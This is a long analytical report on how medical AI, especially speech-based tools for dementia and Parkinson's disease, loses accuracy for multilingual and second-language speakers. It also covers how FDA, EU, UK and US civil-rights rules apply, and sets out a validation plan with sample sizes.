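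*Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), by Shick, Webber and colleagues at the FDA, describes a workshop the agency held in October 2021. Doctors and other providers there wanted a detailed public summary of each regulatory decision, including the physical and social characteristics of the patients in the validation data. Companies replied that their manuals, training and contact with customers already gave users enough information, and that publishing more could expose proprietary information.

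The commercial worry is reasonable for some details, such as which hospitals sold a company its data. It is weak for a table of sensitivity by sex or ethnicity, because a competitor would learn nothing from it about how the model works. Lui and Wang suggest that makers could protect confidential details by publishing ranges or combined figures, and patients' privacy by withholding results for very small groups. But withholding those results would leave out the groups about which least is known. Reporting that a tool found 12 of 15 cases among Pacific Islanders, without giving a hospital or date, does not identify anyone.

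A better reason for caution is that a poor result from 15 cases may be due to chance and could put doctors off using a sound tool for patients it would help. Publishing the confidence interval would reduce that risk without hiding the result, but only if busy readers notice how wide it is.

### Whether the missing results would show a gap

Missing reports matter more because there is evidence that imaging AI works less well for some patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and concluded that several had found lower sensitivity, more missed diagnoses or other gaps for minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic patients. The review did not calculate an average gap because the studies differed too much and many gave too few figures.

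Going by the table in the review by Ojukwu and colleagues, only about four of its 27 studies seem to have compared an imaging tool's accuracy across racial or ethnic groups. Some of the others are about waiting times in emergency departments or who gets a scan, some are general overviews of AI in radiology, and a few concern software that predicts sepsis or death without reading images. The review cites three studies for its statement that FDA-cleared tools have shown substantial differences between racial or ethnic groups. One compared AI with clinicians, and another tested chest X-ray models that researchers had built themselves. The third, on breast ultrasound, has a title that begins "Validating racial and ethnic non-bias". Ojukwu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not apply only to authorised products.

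The stronger evidence comes from individual studies of research models. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models more often labelled sick patients as healthy in underserved groups, with higher rates in combined groups such as Hispanic women. By contrast, the enlarged-heart model that Bissoto and colleagues trained detected a larger share of real cases in Black patients than in white patients. So gaps do occur in this kind of software, but when a subgroup result is missing, it isn't safe to assume that the software performs worse for the minority group.

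No one knows how common such gaps are in products on sale. Walston and colleagues write that little evidence exists to prove or disprove subgroup bias in commercial medical AI. Recall records do not settle the question. In the audit by Windecker and colleagues, makers had reported a clinical study for 30% of recalled devices and 57% of the others. This difference may not mean that devices without a reported study fail more often, because two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, and hardware fails in its own ways. Lin and colleagues describe recalls for short battery life, flipped images, wrong doses and, in one case, low sensitivity, but they mention no difference between patient groups in these examples.

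The quickest way to find out how a product performs in a small patient group would be to combine published studies of that product. Ten studies with 15 cases each from the group would supply 150 cases, if the software versions and patients were similar. Nine of the products that Walston and colleagues reviewed have at least ten published studies, and 16 of the 34 studies of Lunit INSIGHT CXR gave results for at least one patient group. But researchers can only combine results that come with patient numbers, and 27 of the 67 studies that gave results by age did not state how many patients were in each age group.

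## Why speech tools lose accuracy across languages and accents

None of the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to authorised AI devices reported results by language. The evidence on speech-based diagnostic tools comes from research prototypes, mostly for dementia, Parkinson's disease and depression. The Sheffield models raised too many false alarms among healthy multilingual speakers, while Parkinson's models tended to miss patients when researchers applied them to a new language.

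### How a recording becomes a result

Illness can show in speech because speaking takes several steps, and different diseases disturb different ones. *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for speech software in health, groups conditions by the step they disturb. Depression can slow the first step, deciding what to say. Alzheimer's disease makes the next step harder, which is finding the words and building a sentence. Parkinson's disease weakens the movements of the lungs, throat and mouth that produce the sounds in the last step. Using a second language also makes it harder to find words and build sentences, and an accent changes how the sounds are produced, so a healthy person can show some of the same signs as a patient.

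Suppose a healthy woman of 60 takes an English-language test for cognitive decline. She grew up speaking Punjabi in Lahore, left school at 14 and learned English in her twenties.

CognoMemory, a Sheffield tool, asks people about recent news and their schooldays, and has them list as many words of one kind as possible, describe pictures and read a text aloud. A Punjabi speaker may give a short list of animals in English because she knows far more of their names in Punjabi. She may also read slowly because she had little schooling or first learned to read in another script. The standard picture, Cookie Theft, is an American drawing of a mother and two children in a kitchen, and it is easier to describe for someone who recognises the scene at once. Some researchers have replaced it. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reports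 that a 2024 competition gave its Taiwanese volunteers pictures of Taiwanese culture.

Automatic speech recognition then turns the recording into text. Researchers measure its mistakes by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In their survey of speech technology, Lin and colleagues report that commercial systems transcribe second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews. They also warn that software can mistake a long pause for the end of an answer and cut the speaker off. If the woman uses a Punjabi word, a system set to English will probably write down an unrelated English one, and the later stages will work from a sentence that makes no sense.

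The software also measures the sound itself, including pauses, speaking rate and pitch. *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia* (Pérez-Toro, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with Alzheimer's disease pause for longer, probably because they have trouble retrieving words. Healthy people also pause when searching for a word in a second language. In Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word, so *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) predicts that the pitch measures that help detect depression in English will fail there. Even the speed and rhythm at which people repeat "pa-ta-ka", a standard exercise in Parkinson's research, differ between languages, according to *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026).

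The software uses the transcript to calculate linguistic features such as vocabulary range, repetition and noun precision ("bulldog" is more precise than "dog"). A smaller English vocabulary makes several of these features look worse. Some signs reverse between languages. Pérez-Toro and colleagues note that English-speaking patients overuse pronouns, while Bengali-speaking patients underuse them.

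Many bilingual people habitually code-switch, or move between languages while talking. But *Uncovering the Mechanisms Responsible for Why Language Learning May Promote Healthy Cognitive Aging* reports that bilingual people with Alzheimer's disease may do so unintentionally more often. A recording alone can't show whether code-switching is a habit or a symptom, because that depends on how the person used to speak. In *Reported symptoms and patterns of language impairment in bilingual speakers*, de Leon, Allen and colleagues (2026) write that few studies cover bilingual people with primary progressive aphasia, a dementia that begins with language, so nobody knows whether their symptoms differ from those of monolingual patients.

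A classifier combines these features into a score, using patterns it learned from earlier recordings, and a threshold turns the score into a result. Small shifts in the score can therefore produce many more wrong results. If healthy monolingual speakers average 40 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 18, a tool that flags everyone above 60 will wrongly flag 13% of them. If healthy multilingual speakers average 52 with the same spread, it will wrongly flag 33%. This 12-point shift would be enough to produce the two rates in the Sheffield study.

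### What the Sheffield study found

Pahar and colleagues recorded 263 hours of speech from 1,395 people. They trained their models mainly on 974 people who spoke only English, of whom 56 had dementia, 150 had mild cognitive impairment and 768 were healthy. They then tested the models on the other 421 people, all healthy. The table shows how the best-performing models labelled them.

| Group | People | Average age | Labelled healthy | Labelled mild impairment | Labelled dementia |
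|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, younger | 163 | 48 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| English only, older | 56 | 83 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Somali | 54 | 41 | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 65% | 10% | 25% |

The false positive rate was 12% to 16% in the monolingual groups and 28% to 37% in the multilingual ones. The models also misclassified a quarter of the healthy South Asian volunteers in Sheffield as having dementia, the more serious label, compared with 7% of those in Bradford. Pahar and colleagues link this difference to the South Yorkshire accent, but that is a guess, because each group had only about 50 people and the two may have differed in schooling or fluency.

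The researchers found no significant difference in word error rate between monolingual and multilingual speakers, so poor transcription may not explain the false alarms. NeMo, the system that supplied the text for the models, had an error rate of 39% for healthy monolingual speakers and 37% to 43% for the multilingual groups. Two other systems did worse for Somali speakers. Whisper, for example, had an error rate of 60% for them and 39% for healthy monolingual speakers. NeMo probably didn't cause much of the gap for Somali speakers, but it might have for South Asian speakers, because measuring errors requires a human transcript and only 14 of the 101 South Asian speakers had one. NeMo's transcripts were also poor for every group, with about 40 errors for every 100 words.

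The accuracy gap between monolingual and multilingual speakers came mostly from what people said and much less from how they sounded. Models that used only acoustic features showed no significant difference between the two groups, but they correctly identified only 67% of healthy people on average. Models that used the transcript correctly identified 71% to 73% on average but did significantly worse for multilingual speakers. A developer who chose the acoustic models to avoid this gap would wrongly flag about a third of healthy people.

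Pahar and colleagues also compared the groups on each of the 14 prompts. The transcript-based models did worse for multilingual speakers on the questions about news and schooldays, the fluency exercises and the reading task. Across three types of model, 12 of the 42 comparisons were significant, when about two would be expected by chance. None of the 12 involved an acoustic model. Part of the reason may be the place names that healthy South Asian speakers and people with dementia both tended to mention. Healthy monolingual people often named British prime ministers as well.

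The models also estimated scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. The typical error was 1.5 points for monolingual speakers and 2.4 for multilingual speakers. Using words instead of sound reduced the error for monolingual speakers from 1.78 to 1.50 points but made almost no difference for multilingual speakers (2.40 and 2.39).

Pahar and colleagues also trained models on DementiaBank, a public collection of American recordings that much dementia research relies on, and tested them on one picture-description task. These models correctly classified 70% of healthy monolingual speakers as healthy, compared with 58% of healthy multilingual speakers. Pahar and colleagues describe this as a stronger bias than in their own data, and it affected more types of model, since the acoustic models also did worse for multilingual speakers this time. But the 12-point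 gap is smaller than the 20-point gap between the main false positive rates, and the two are not directly comparable because one averages several types of model and the other covers only the best. Developers who train on a free, well-known dataset can introduce its bias into their models.

No multilingual person with cognitive impairment had enough English to finish the test, so the researchers could not measure its sensitivity in these communities. Without that figure, nobody can safely raise the threshold for multilingual speakers to reduce false alarms.

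The multilingual volunteers were also much younger than the patients in the training data, who averaged about 70. Age is unlikely to explain the false alarms, though, because the monolingual group with an average age of 48 had the fewest. At their age, few of the flagged volunteers are likely to have had undiagnosed dementia.

Recording conditions are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. Many multilingual volunteers took the test in community centres, where there was background noise and staff sometimes helped. Noise alone should have affected the acoustic models most, and those showed no gap. But if the transcripts included helpers' words, only the models that used text would have been affected. The study's participant table gives age and sex but not schooling or English fluency, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from speaking English as a second language.

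### Which remedies helped

*The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of narrowing gaps like these, using recordings of 2,058 people from a competition run by the US National Institute on Aging. About 80% of the speakers used English, 17.5% Spanish and 2% Mandarin. Of the 2,058, 1,140 were healthy, 268 had mild cognitive impairment and 650 had Alzheimer's disease.

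They tried each remedy on one or both of two models. The first, SpeechCARE, came fourth among 67 teams in the competition. It analyses sound and transcript separately, then adjusts their relative weights for each person. Its developers report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88 (Zolnoori, Azadmaleki and colleagues, 2025, *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge*). For a test with two outcomes, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second model adapts Whisper, which OpenAI built to transcribe speech.

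Haghbin and colleagues calculated the share of people in each diagnostic category (healthy, mild impairment, Alzheimer's) that each model labelled correctly, then averaged the three shares. They call this average sensitivity, but it also counts healthy people correctly labelled healthy. Guessing would score 33%. On this measure, SpeechCARE scored 57% for English speakers and 45% for Spanish speakers, and the Whisper-based model scored 62% and 48%.

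The accuracy gap may come more from the data than from the language. More than 90% of the Spanish recordings were of people reading sentences aloud, while many English speakers described pictures. People reading a printed sentence have little chance to struggle to find a word or forget their point. Because task and language overlap so closely, it is impossible to tell from this dataset which one caused the gap.

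A worse flaw in the Mandarin recordings is that all 43 speakers had mild cognitive impairment. Both models learned to give that label to every Mandarin speaker and scored close to 100%. A buyer who saw only that score might conclude that the tool worked best in Mandarin. The researchers then retrained the models on a separate Mandarin collection that included healthy people. The retrained models scored about 0.83 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, but the test covered only 19 people.

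The table shows the remedies with the clearest results for language.

| Remedy | Model | Spanish speakers, before and after | English speakers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse Spanish transcripts with a text model trained only on Spanish | SpeechCARE | 45% → 53% | 57%, should not change |
| Give more weight in training to rare combinations of language and diagnosis | Whisper-based | 48% → 54% | 62% → 67% |
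| Add converted voices of people over 80 and give more weight to rare combinations of age and diagnosis | SpeechCARE | 45% → 43% | 57% → 66% |

The Spanish text model narrowed the gap the most, since it does not process English speakers' transcripts. Reweighting by language improved results for both groups but left the gap almost unchanged at about 14 points. The third remedy raised the score of its target group, people over 80, from 46% to 61% but did nothing for Spanish speakers. Developers therefore have to recheck every group after improving results for one.

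Several other methods did not help Spanish speakers. The researchers created extra training data by altering recordings, converting one person's voice into another's and generating synthetic speech. They also adjusted the thresholds for each group after training, with no measurable effect on Spanish results. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises the model if a second program can guess a speaker's language or age from its internal calculations, brought little improvement. Lin and colleagues explain that such methods struggle with speech because accent, identity and meaning share one continuous signal, so removing one can damage the others. By contrast, a developer can delete a word from a text or crop a face out of a photograph.

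The gains are also uncertain. The test set held only 79 Spanish speakers, and the published intervals come from retraining the model five times, so they reflect variation in training, not how much the result would change with other patients. Zolnoori and colleagues, from the same Columbia University group, earlier reported a 16% improvement for Spanish speakers from changing the text model. The group's transcription error rates are uncertain too. Both papers used Whisper on the same dataset and checked samples of the same size, but one reports a Mandarin error rate of 32% and the other reports 86%, from a sample with nine Mandarin recordings.

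### Moving a tool to a new language

Developers without patient recordings in a language may hope that a model trained in another language will work. Pérez-Toro and colleagues tested this with people who described the Cookie Theft picture in their native language. They trained models on 117 English speakers, holding some back for testing, and then tested the models unchanged on 94 Spanish speakers from Chile. About half of each group had Alzheimer's disease.

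| Features used | AUC in English | AUC in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, such as pauses and word length | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Vocabulary, such as the precision of nouns | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Timing features transferred fairly well from English to Spanish, but vocabulary features did not, which fits the Sheffield finding that bias came mainly through words. The model that performed best in English had the largest drop in performance in Spanish, so a developer who picked a model on English results alone would have made a poor choice for Chile.

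The result for timing is less secure than it looks because Pérez-Toro and colleagues reported the model settings that scored best across the two languages, so the Spanish results helped to choose the model they were supposed to test. With a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, the timing features scored no better than 0.46 in Spanish, which is worse than guessing. The study supports the plausible idea that pauses are a sign of Alzheimer's disease in any language, but only for one type of model.

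Speech tools for Parkinson's disease may also depend on language, even though the disease mainly affects movement. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (Plantinga, Cordelle and colleagues, 2025) found that models using only the words people said detected the disease as well as models using the sound of their voices.

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection*, recreated a common situation in which a developer can recruit healthy volunteers in a new language but no patients. They trained models to detect Parkinson's using speech from patients and healthy people in two of three languages (Czech, German and Spanish), but only from healthy people in the third. The models learned to associate the third language with health, so they correctly classified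 most of its healthy speakers but missed many of its patients. A threshold set to catch 90% of patients caught far fewer in the new language.

The Sheffield training data had the same imbalance, with healthy multilingual speakers and no multilingual patients, but it led to false alarms instead of missed cases. One likely reason is that it included so few multilingual speakers. In each round, Pahar and colleagues trained on about 40 people from the community they were testing and 974 monolingual speakers. In the Parkinson's study, healthy speakers of the new language made up between a tenth and a quarter of the training data, enough for the model to learn the shortcut. Developers therefore cannot assume they know whether a missing group will lead to false alarms or missed cases.

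Kim and colleagues proposed a correction that uses a separate language-identification program to predict part of each person's speech measurements, then subtracts that part. The average F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.87, but the test sets had about five patients for every healthy person, so a program that flagged everybody would score 0.91. The correction could also be overfitted. They fitted it to fewer than 200 healthy speakers, with 256 adjustable values for each measurement, which is enough to match those speakers perfectly. A new healthy speaker might then look as unusual as a patient. Their definition of a good screening result requires at least 75% sensitivity but no minimum specificity, so a tool with this problem could still meet it.

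Differences between recordings can also be mistaken for differences between languages. Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, trained Parkinson's models on Spanish speakers in quiet conditions and tested them on other Spanish speakers in noisy ones, then did the reverse. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell by about 12 points even though the language stayed the same. Models trained on noisy recordings performed better on quiet ones than models trained on quiet recordings did on noisy ones. The largest drop, 32 points, occurred with a standard set of acoustic features that the Sheffield models also used. Only 40 people supplied the noisy recordings, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

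In one study, models pretrained on many languages had no consistent advantage over models pretrained only on English, which is a reason not to treat "multilingual" in a product description as evidence of accuracy. The study's Parkinson's models also gave high scores to people with dementia. If a model responds to unusual speech of any kind, it might also give high scores to people with unfamiliar accents.

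In studies of depression, careless testing can hide this loss of accuracy. Researchers often cut each interview into short clips and divide the clips at random between training and testing. The same person can then appear in both sets, so the model can score well by recognising the voice. Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, found that this mistake alone raised the F1 score for Mandarin speakers from 0.63 to 0.86. They also found that larger models did better in English but worse across languages.

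### Several languages, or one language spoken as a second

A developer can truthfully call a tool multilingual after testing it on native speakers of English, Spanish and Mandarin, but those tests don't show whether it works for a Somali speaker tested in English. Working across languages is a different requirement from working across levels of fluency in one language, and evidence about one does not transfer to the other. A woman from Santiago might need an accurate Spanish model at home and, after moving to Houston, an English model that can tell hesitations caused by speaking a second language from those caused by illness.

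Most published work is of the first kind, and some of it is weaker than it appears. Abdelhalim and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.82 across English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. But their Arabic and Hindi data are translated transcripts of English speakers in Pittsburgh, so no Arabic or Hindi speaker took the test. Translated text contains no accent or hesitation in the new language, and it may carry over signs of illness specific to English. The Chinese score was 0.96, but they note that the Chinese data include nobody without dementia, so a program that labelled everyone as ill would score 1. When they left Hindi out of training, the Hindi score fell to 0.61, compared with 0.82 for a model trained on Hindi alone.

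The Sheffield study is the only one described here that tested second-language speakers of a single language. A fuller version would include people with dementia as well as healthy volunteers, all taking the same tasks in similar rooms. It would record each person's first language, schooling, fluency and age when they learned English, so researchers could separate their effects. Ideally, it would also test people in both their languages.

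Such a study is difficult because illness can damage one language more than another. *The influence of bilingualism on the assessment and treatment* describes a man with primary progressive aphasia who had spoken Italian and English about equally well before he fell ill. He then named objects and read less well in English, his second language, than in Italian, and his English speech contained fewer meaningful words. A test in English alone would have made him look more impaired than a test in Italian. This is only one case, but other researchers have described bilingual people with dementia who went back to their first language. This may partly explain why the Sheffield team found no impaired volunteers who could complete the test, though some may never have spoken much English.

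Pahar and colleagues suggest adding assessments designed for use across cultures, such as the Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale. Another option is a speech tool in the patient's first language, but training one would require recordings of patients, and none of these studies had any in Somali, Punjabi or Urdu. Until someone collects them, adjusting an English-language model can reduce false alarms among people who speak English well enough to finish the test, but it cannot help patients who no longer speak it that well.

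## How the rules apply to speech tools used with multilingual patients

The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices recommends analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment. Neither that list nor the evidence requirements in the EU's device regulations mentions language, although it may affect a speech tool more than any of the listed factors. Anyone who wants accuracy measured by language has to rely on general wording in these documents, the tool's label or civil rights law.

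### Whether language is a subgroup in law

The FDA's list ends with "other relevant confounding factors that may impact the device performance". Language is hard to exclude from these factors for a tool that flagged a third of healthy multilingual speakers in Sheffield. The list also includes device configurations, which would cover a tool with a language menu. In its advice on representative data, the FDA asks developers to describe "any factors that may impact signals analyzed during data acquisition", such as whether the patient is resting or standing. A patient's language changes a voice recording at least as much as these do.

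A developer can follow this advice and still measure the wrong groups, because ethnicity is a poor substitute for language. Suppose a study tests 100 healthy Hispanic volunteers in English. Eighty grew up speaking English and have the Sheffield false positive rate for monolingual speakers, 13%. Twenty learned it as adults and have the multilingual rate, 33%. The developer would report a 17% false positive rate for Hispanic volunteers, which looks close to the 13% for everyone else.

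A tool's label gives the FDA a firmer basis for asking about language, because a tool labelled for all adults over 55 needs evidence about second-language speakers, while one labelled only for native speakers does not. MedTech Dive reported that Sonja Fulmer, a senior FDA official for digital health, said the agency had turned down products whose performance data did not represent patients adequately. The FDA keeps refusals confidential, so it is unclear whether language has ever been the reason.

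The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI comes closer to mentioning language. Innolitics, a consultancy, lists "Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy levels" under subgroup performance in its table of skills the FDA might test. That wording comes from Innolitics, as the FDA's web page for the paper lists only broad topics. Dialects and accents are variations within a language, so a tool could handle Scottish and Nigerian English well and still fail in Punjabi, or with someone who learned English at 40. The paper also covers only generative AI, and Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away. One of its proposed methods, testing a device on actors who play patients, would be little use for a speech diagnostic, because an actor can put on an accent but can't reproduce the speech of someone who is losing a second language.

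The EU AI Act's bias duties could cover language more directly, if they ever apply to medical devices. Article 10 requires data suited to the groups on whom a system will be used and to the "behavioural" setting. Second-language speakers are such a group, and switching between languages is a behaviour. Developers must also look for bias that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language. The Charter binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law, not private companies. A developer might therefore argue that its product cannot breach the Charter, but this argument is weak because Article 10 concerns the effect on people's rights, not who is legally answerable for it.

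Recording that a patient's first language is Somali, rather than only that English is their second language, all but reveals their ethnic origin, which EU law treats as sensitive. A developer who wants results for Somali speakers would therefore probably need the AI Act's new permission to use sensitive data to find bias.

EU device law requires manufacturers to supply instructions in the languages each member state specifies, so a Portuguese doctor can read the manual. This rule does not require evidence that the test works in Portuguese.

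In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects ethnic and national origin, but not language itself. It forbids neutral-looking practices that put people of a particular origin at a disadvantage without good justification. An NHS memory clinic that relied on an English-only tool might have to justify it in court, because patients in Britain can sue over unintended effects.

### What US language-access law adds

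US civil rights law treats language as an aspect of national origin. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against San Francisco's school system for giving no help to Chinese-speaking pupils who did not understand English. The 2024 regulation under Section 1557 defines national origin to include the "linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group. This strengthens the case that hospitals must check whether speech tools use inputs that measure a protected trait, because a voice recording contains those characteristics. A hospital could argue that recording an accent is not the same as measuring it, and the regulation does not settle the question.

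Another part of the regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, requires the hospital to take reasonable steps to give each patient with limited English meaningful access to care. It must provide free, accurate and timely language help, such as a qualified interpreter. A person can have limited English for some purposes and not others, so someone who can book an appointment by phone may still know too little English for a test that scores vocabulary.

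The regulation also restricts machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the result when accuracy is essential, or when the text is technical or critical to a patient's access to care. One cheap design transcribes a patient's Spanish, translates it into English and runs an English dementia model on the translation. A hospital using it would arguably need a translator to check every translated transcript, which would remove most of the saving. The check would not make the test valid, because a good translator may turn halting Spanish into fluent English.

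Federal enforcement of these duties is likely to be weaker than in 2024. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 executive order on services for people with limited English. Neither that step nor HHS's July 2026 rule on disparate impact changed the Section 1557 regulation, so its language rules still bind hospitals, though not developers. A company may lawfully sell an English-only tool, but each hospital that buys it must arrange another kind of assessment for patients the tool doesn't suit.

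### Whether a speech tool can avoid FDA review

The statute does not exempt decision support software that analyses "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system". Software that measures pauses and pitch in a recording fits that description. A maker might try to qualify for the exemption by using one program to transcribe the consultation and another to read the text. Notes in a patient's record look more like ordinary medical information than a signal. The FDA defines a software function as a distinct purpose of the product, so the maker could ask it to consider the two programs separately.

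The second program would probably still fail the requirement that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A doctor can check a warning about two drugs against a reference book, but cannot tell from a transcript whether imprecise nouns point to dementia in a particular patient. This is even harder if the patient spoke Mandarin and the doctor does not. The FDA is also considering whether users of generative AI know enough to judge its outputs for themselves, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

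Developers can avoid review more easily by marketing a speech tool as a wellness product. The FDA's guidance allows claims about mental acuity, such as concentration and problem-solving, for these products if the claims do not refer to a disease. An app could therefore score a user's "verbal sharpness" from a daily recording without review. A healthy Punjabi speaker who scored badly in English might be alarmed enough to see a doctor, though no regulator would have checked whether the score was valid for her.

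The FDA also exempts computerised cognitive assessment aids from the 510(k) process under 21 CFR 882.1470. These prescription products score a person's current mental function and must not claim to identify a disease. A speech tool might qualify if it reported only that language function was low, although the exemption does not cover devices that use a fundamentally different technology. Exempt products must still meet special controls, including a label that describes the intended patients.

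It is hard to find a tool that the FDA has authorised to diagnose a disease from speech, so this section cannot quote the language limits on an authorised label. One may exist, but the FDA's list sorts AI devices by medical specialty, not by whether they analyse voices. Two publicised products have Breakthrough designation, which speeds up FDA review but does not permit sales. One is a voice test for heart failure from Noah Labs (2026). Medical Device Network reported that the company expected EU approval by mid-2026 and had yet to start its US trial. The other is an Aural Analytics app that monitors amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease (Boyle, 2023, *FDA grants Aural Analytics breakthrough device designation*). Headlines such as Speech Technology's *Aural Analytics Gets FDA Approval* are unreliable, because the press uses "approval" for anything from a registration to full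 premarket approval.

### Difficult cases

Suppose the FDA has cleared a speech test for dementia, in English, for adults over 55. The label does not mention first languages.

Device law does not prevent a retired cook who speaks Cantonese at home, and English well enough for work, from taking the test in English, because the label covers him. The Sheffield researchers admitted multilingual volunteers if they could complete the assessment in English, and a label based on that criterion would cover any patient who could do the same. Under Section 1557, a hospital that knows Cantonese is his stronger language should offer him an assessment in it. If none is available, the doctor should treat a bad score as a reason for further assessment and not as a sign of disease.

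A patient may answer a speech test in a mixture of English and Spanish, as she does at home. In *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely*, Saunders, Haider and colleagues (2026) draw on experience in seven countries, including Ghana and Taiwan, and report that frequent switching between languages in multilingual households complicates both data collection and modelling. The maker has to decide whether the software ignores the Spanish, scores it or rejects the recording. Suppose 100 people with dementia take the test and 30 of them mix languages. The software rejects 15 of those 30 recordings and detects dementia in nine of the other 15. It also detects dementia in 59 of the 70 people who do not mix languages. If the maker leaves out the rejected recordings, it can report a sensitivity of 80% (68 of 85), although the software detected dementia in only nine of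 the 30 people who mix languages.

When a patient speaks through an interpreter, the software may analyse the interpreter's healthy voice and well-formed sentences, and so could miss the patient's illness. Some tasks, such as reading a passage aloud, do not work in translation. The regulation requires a qualified interpreter to leave nothing out and to preserve the speaker's tone, but even a perfect interpreter cannot reproduce the pauses of someone searching for a word. A hospital could therefore meet its duty to provide an interpreter and still get a worthless result. The interpreter should instead help a clinician carry out an ordinary assessment.

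Device law does not stop a doctor from using the test on a patient with almost no English, but the result is close to meaningless, and a hospital that used the test in place of a proper assessment would probably breach Section 1557. The maker could prevent most such cases by having the software ask which language the patient knows best and withhold a score for people it was not tested on. The FDA accepts that on-screen features like this can control risks. A relative or the referring doctor should answer the question, since the patient may have dementia.

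Finally, the maker translates the questions into Spanish, switches the speech recogniser to Spanish and starts selling the test to clinics in Texas. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k), but makers judge this themselves and keep their reasoning on file. The maker would be wrong to treat the move to Spanish as only a change of wording, because the model that did best in English in the study by Pérez-Toro and colleagues did much worse in Spanish. A pre-authorised change control plan would not normally allow the move unless the label already covered Spanish.

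### A validation plan for one tool in three languages

Suppose a company wants to sell a test that helps US doctors decide whether adults over 60 with memory complaints need a full assessment. Patients can take it in English, Spanish or Mandarin.

For each language, the company should recruit people who grew up speaking it and people who learned it later. The later learners might include Punjabi speakers tested in English, speakers of Mexico's Indigenous languages tested in Spanish, and Cantonese speakers tested in Mandarin. Each of the six groups needs people with and without cognitive impairment. Everyone should take the test in the same kinds of room on the same equipment. If patients were recorded in clinics and healthy volunteers in community centres, the model could look accurate by detecting differences in background noise.

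The company also has to measure how well the later learners speak the language, but a fluency test on the day would mislead because the disease itself erodes a second language. Excluding everyone below a certain level would remove many of the patients the study needs. This may partly explain why nobody with cognitive impairment qualified for the multilingual groups in Sheffield. Each person's history would be a better measure, such as when they learned the language, how many years they were schooled in it, and a relative's account of how well they spoke it ten years ago.

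The tasks need adapting as well as translating. An English test that asks for words beginning with F has no direct equivalent in written Chinese, so the Mandarin version could ask for animals instead. People who never learned to read well need an alternative to reading aloud, because differences in literacy can bias results, as Saunders and colleagues report from Colombia. The FDA's draft suggests that devices resembling questionnaires may need evidence that they measure what they are supposed to (construct validity). Here the company should show, for each language, that the score reflects memory loss rather than years spent in school or speaking the language.

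#### The reference standard

If the reference standard also depends on fluency, it can hide the tool's bias. Suppose 100 healthy people take the test in their second language and the tool flags 33. The company checks them with an English memory test that wrongly labels 20 of those 33 as impaired, because poor English lowers scores on that test too. Those 20 would then count as correct detections, leaving 13 false alarms among the 80 people labelled healthy, a rate of 16% instead of 33%. Most of the measured gap with monolingual speakers would disappear.

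Translating a memory test does not remove this problem, because its cut-off scores are based on people with a particular language and education. Saunders and colleagues call for separate norms for non-European languages. In the Sheffield study, volunteers took the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a paper test, and the researchers converted the scores to the scale of the Mini-Mental State Examination. That conversion may be less accurate for some communities.

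In the plan, two clinicians who speak the patient's strongest language would diagnose each patient separately, without seeing the tool's result, and a third would settle disagreements. They would use tests with norms for that language and interview a relative about everyday tasks, such as handling money. If there are too few such clinicians, interpreters trained for memory testing could help, and the company should report diagnoses made with interpreters separately. Brain scans or blood tests for Alzheimer's proteins would provide a check that doesn't depend on language. They can't replace the clinical diagnosis, because some people with the proteins have no symptoms and some dementias have other causes.

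#### Sample sizes

The company expects 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity in every group, and promises at least 75% on both measures. With two minimums in each of six groups, the study must meet 12. The table shows roughly how many people the study needs, using 95% confidence and assuming the results are independent.

| Aim | With the condition, per group | Without it, per group | Total | Chance that one language meets all its minimums | Chance that all three do |
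|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of meeting each minimum | 130 | 130 | 1,600 | 41% | 7% |
| 80% chance for each language | 200 | 200 | 2,400 | 80% | 51% |
| 80% chance for all three together | 255 | 255 | 3,050 | 93% | 80% |

The middle row is the sensible choice if the company lets each language pass or fail separately, so that a poor result in Mandarin does not delay the English version. A minimum for each group would also go beyond the FDA's draft, which asks for a subgroup large enough for a statistically powered analysis only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

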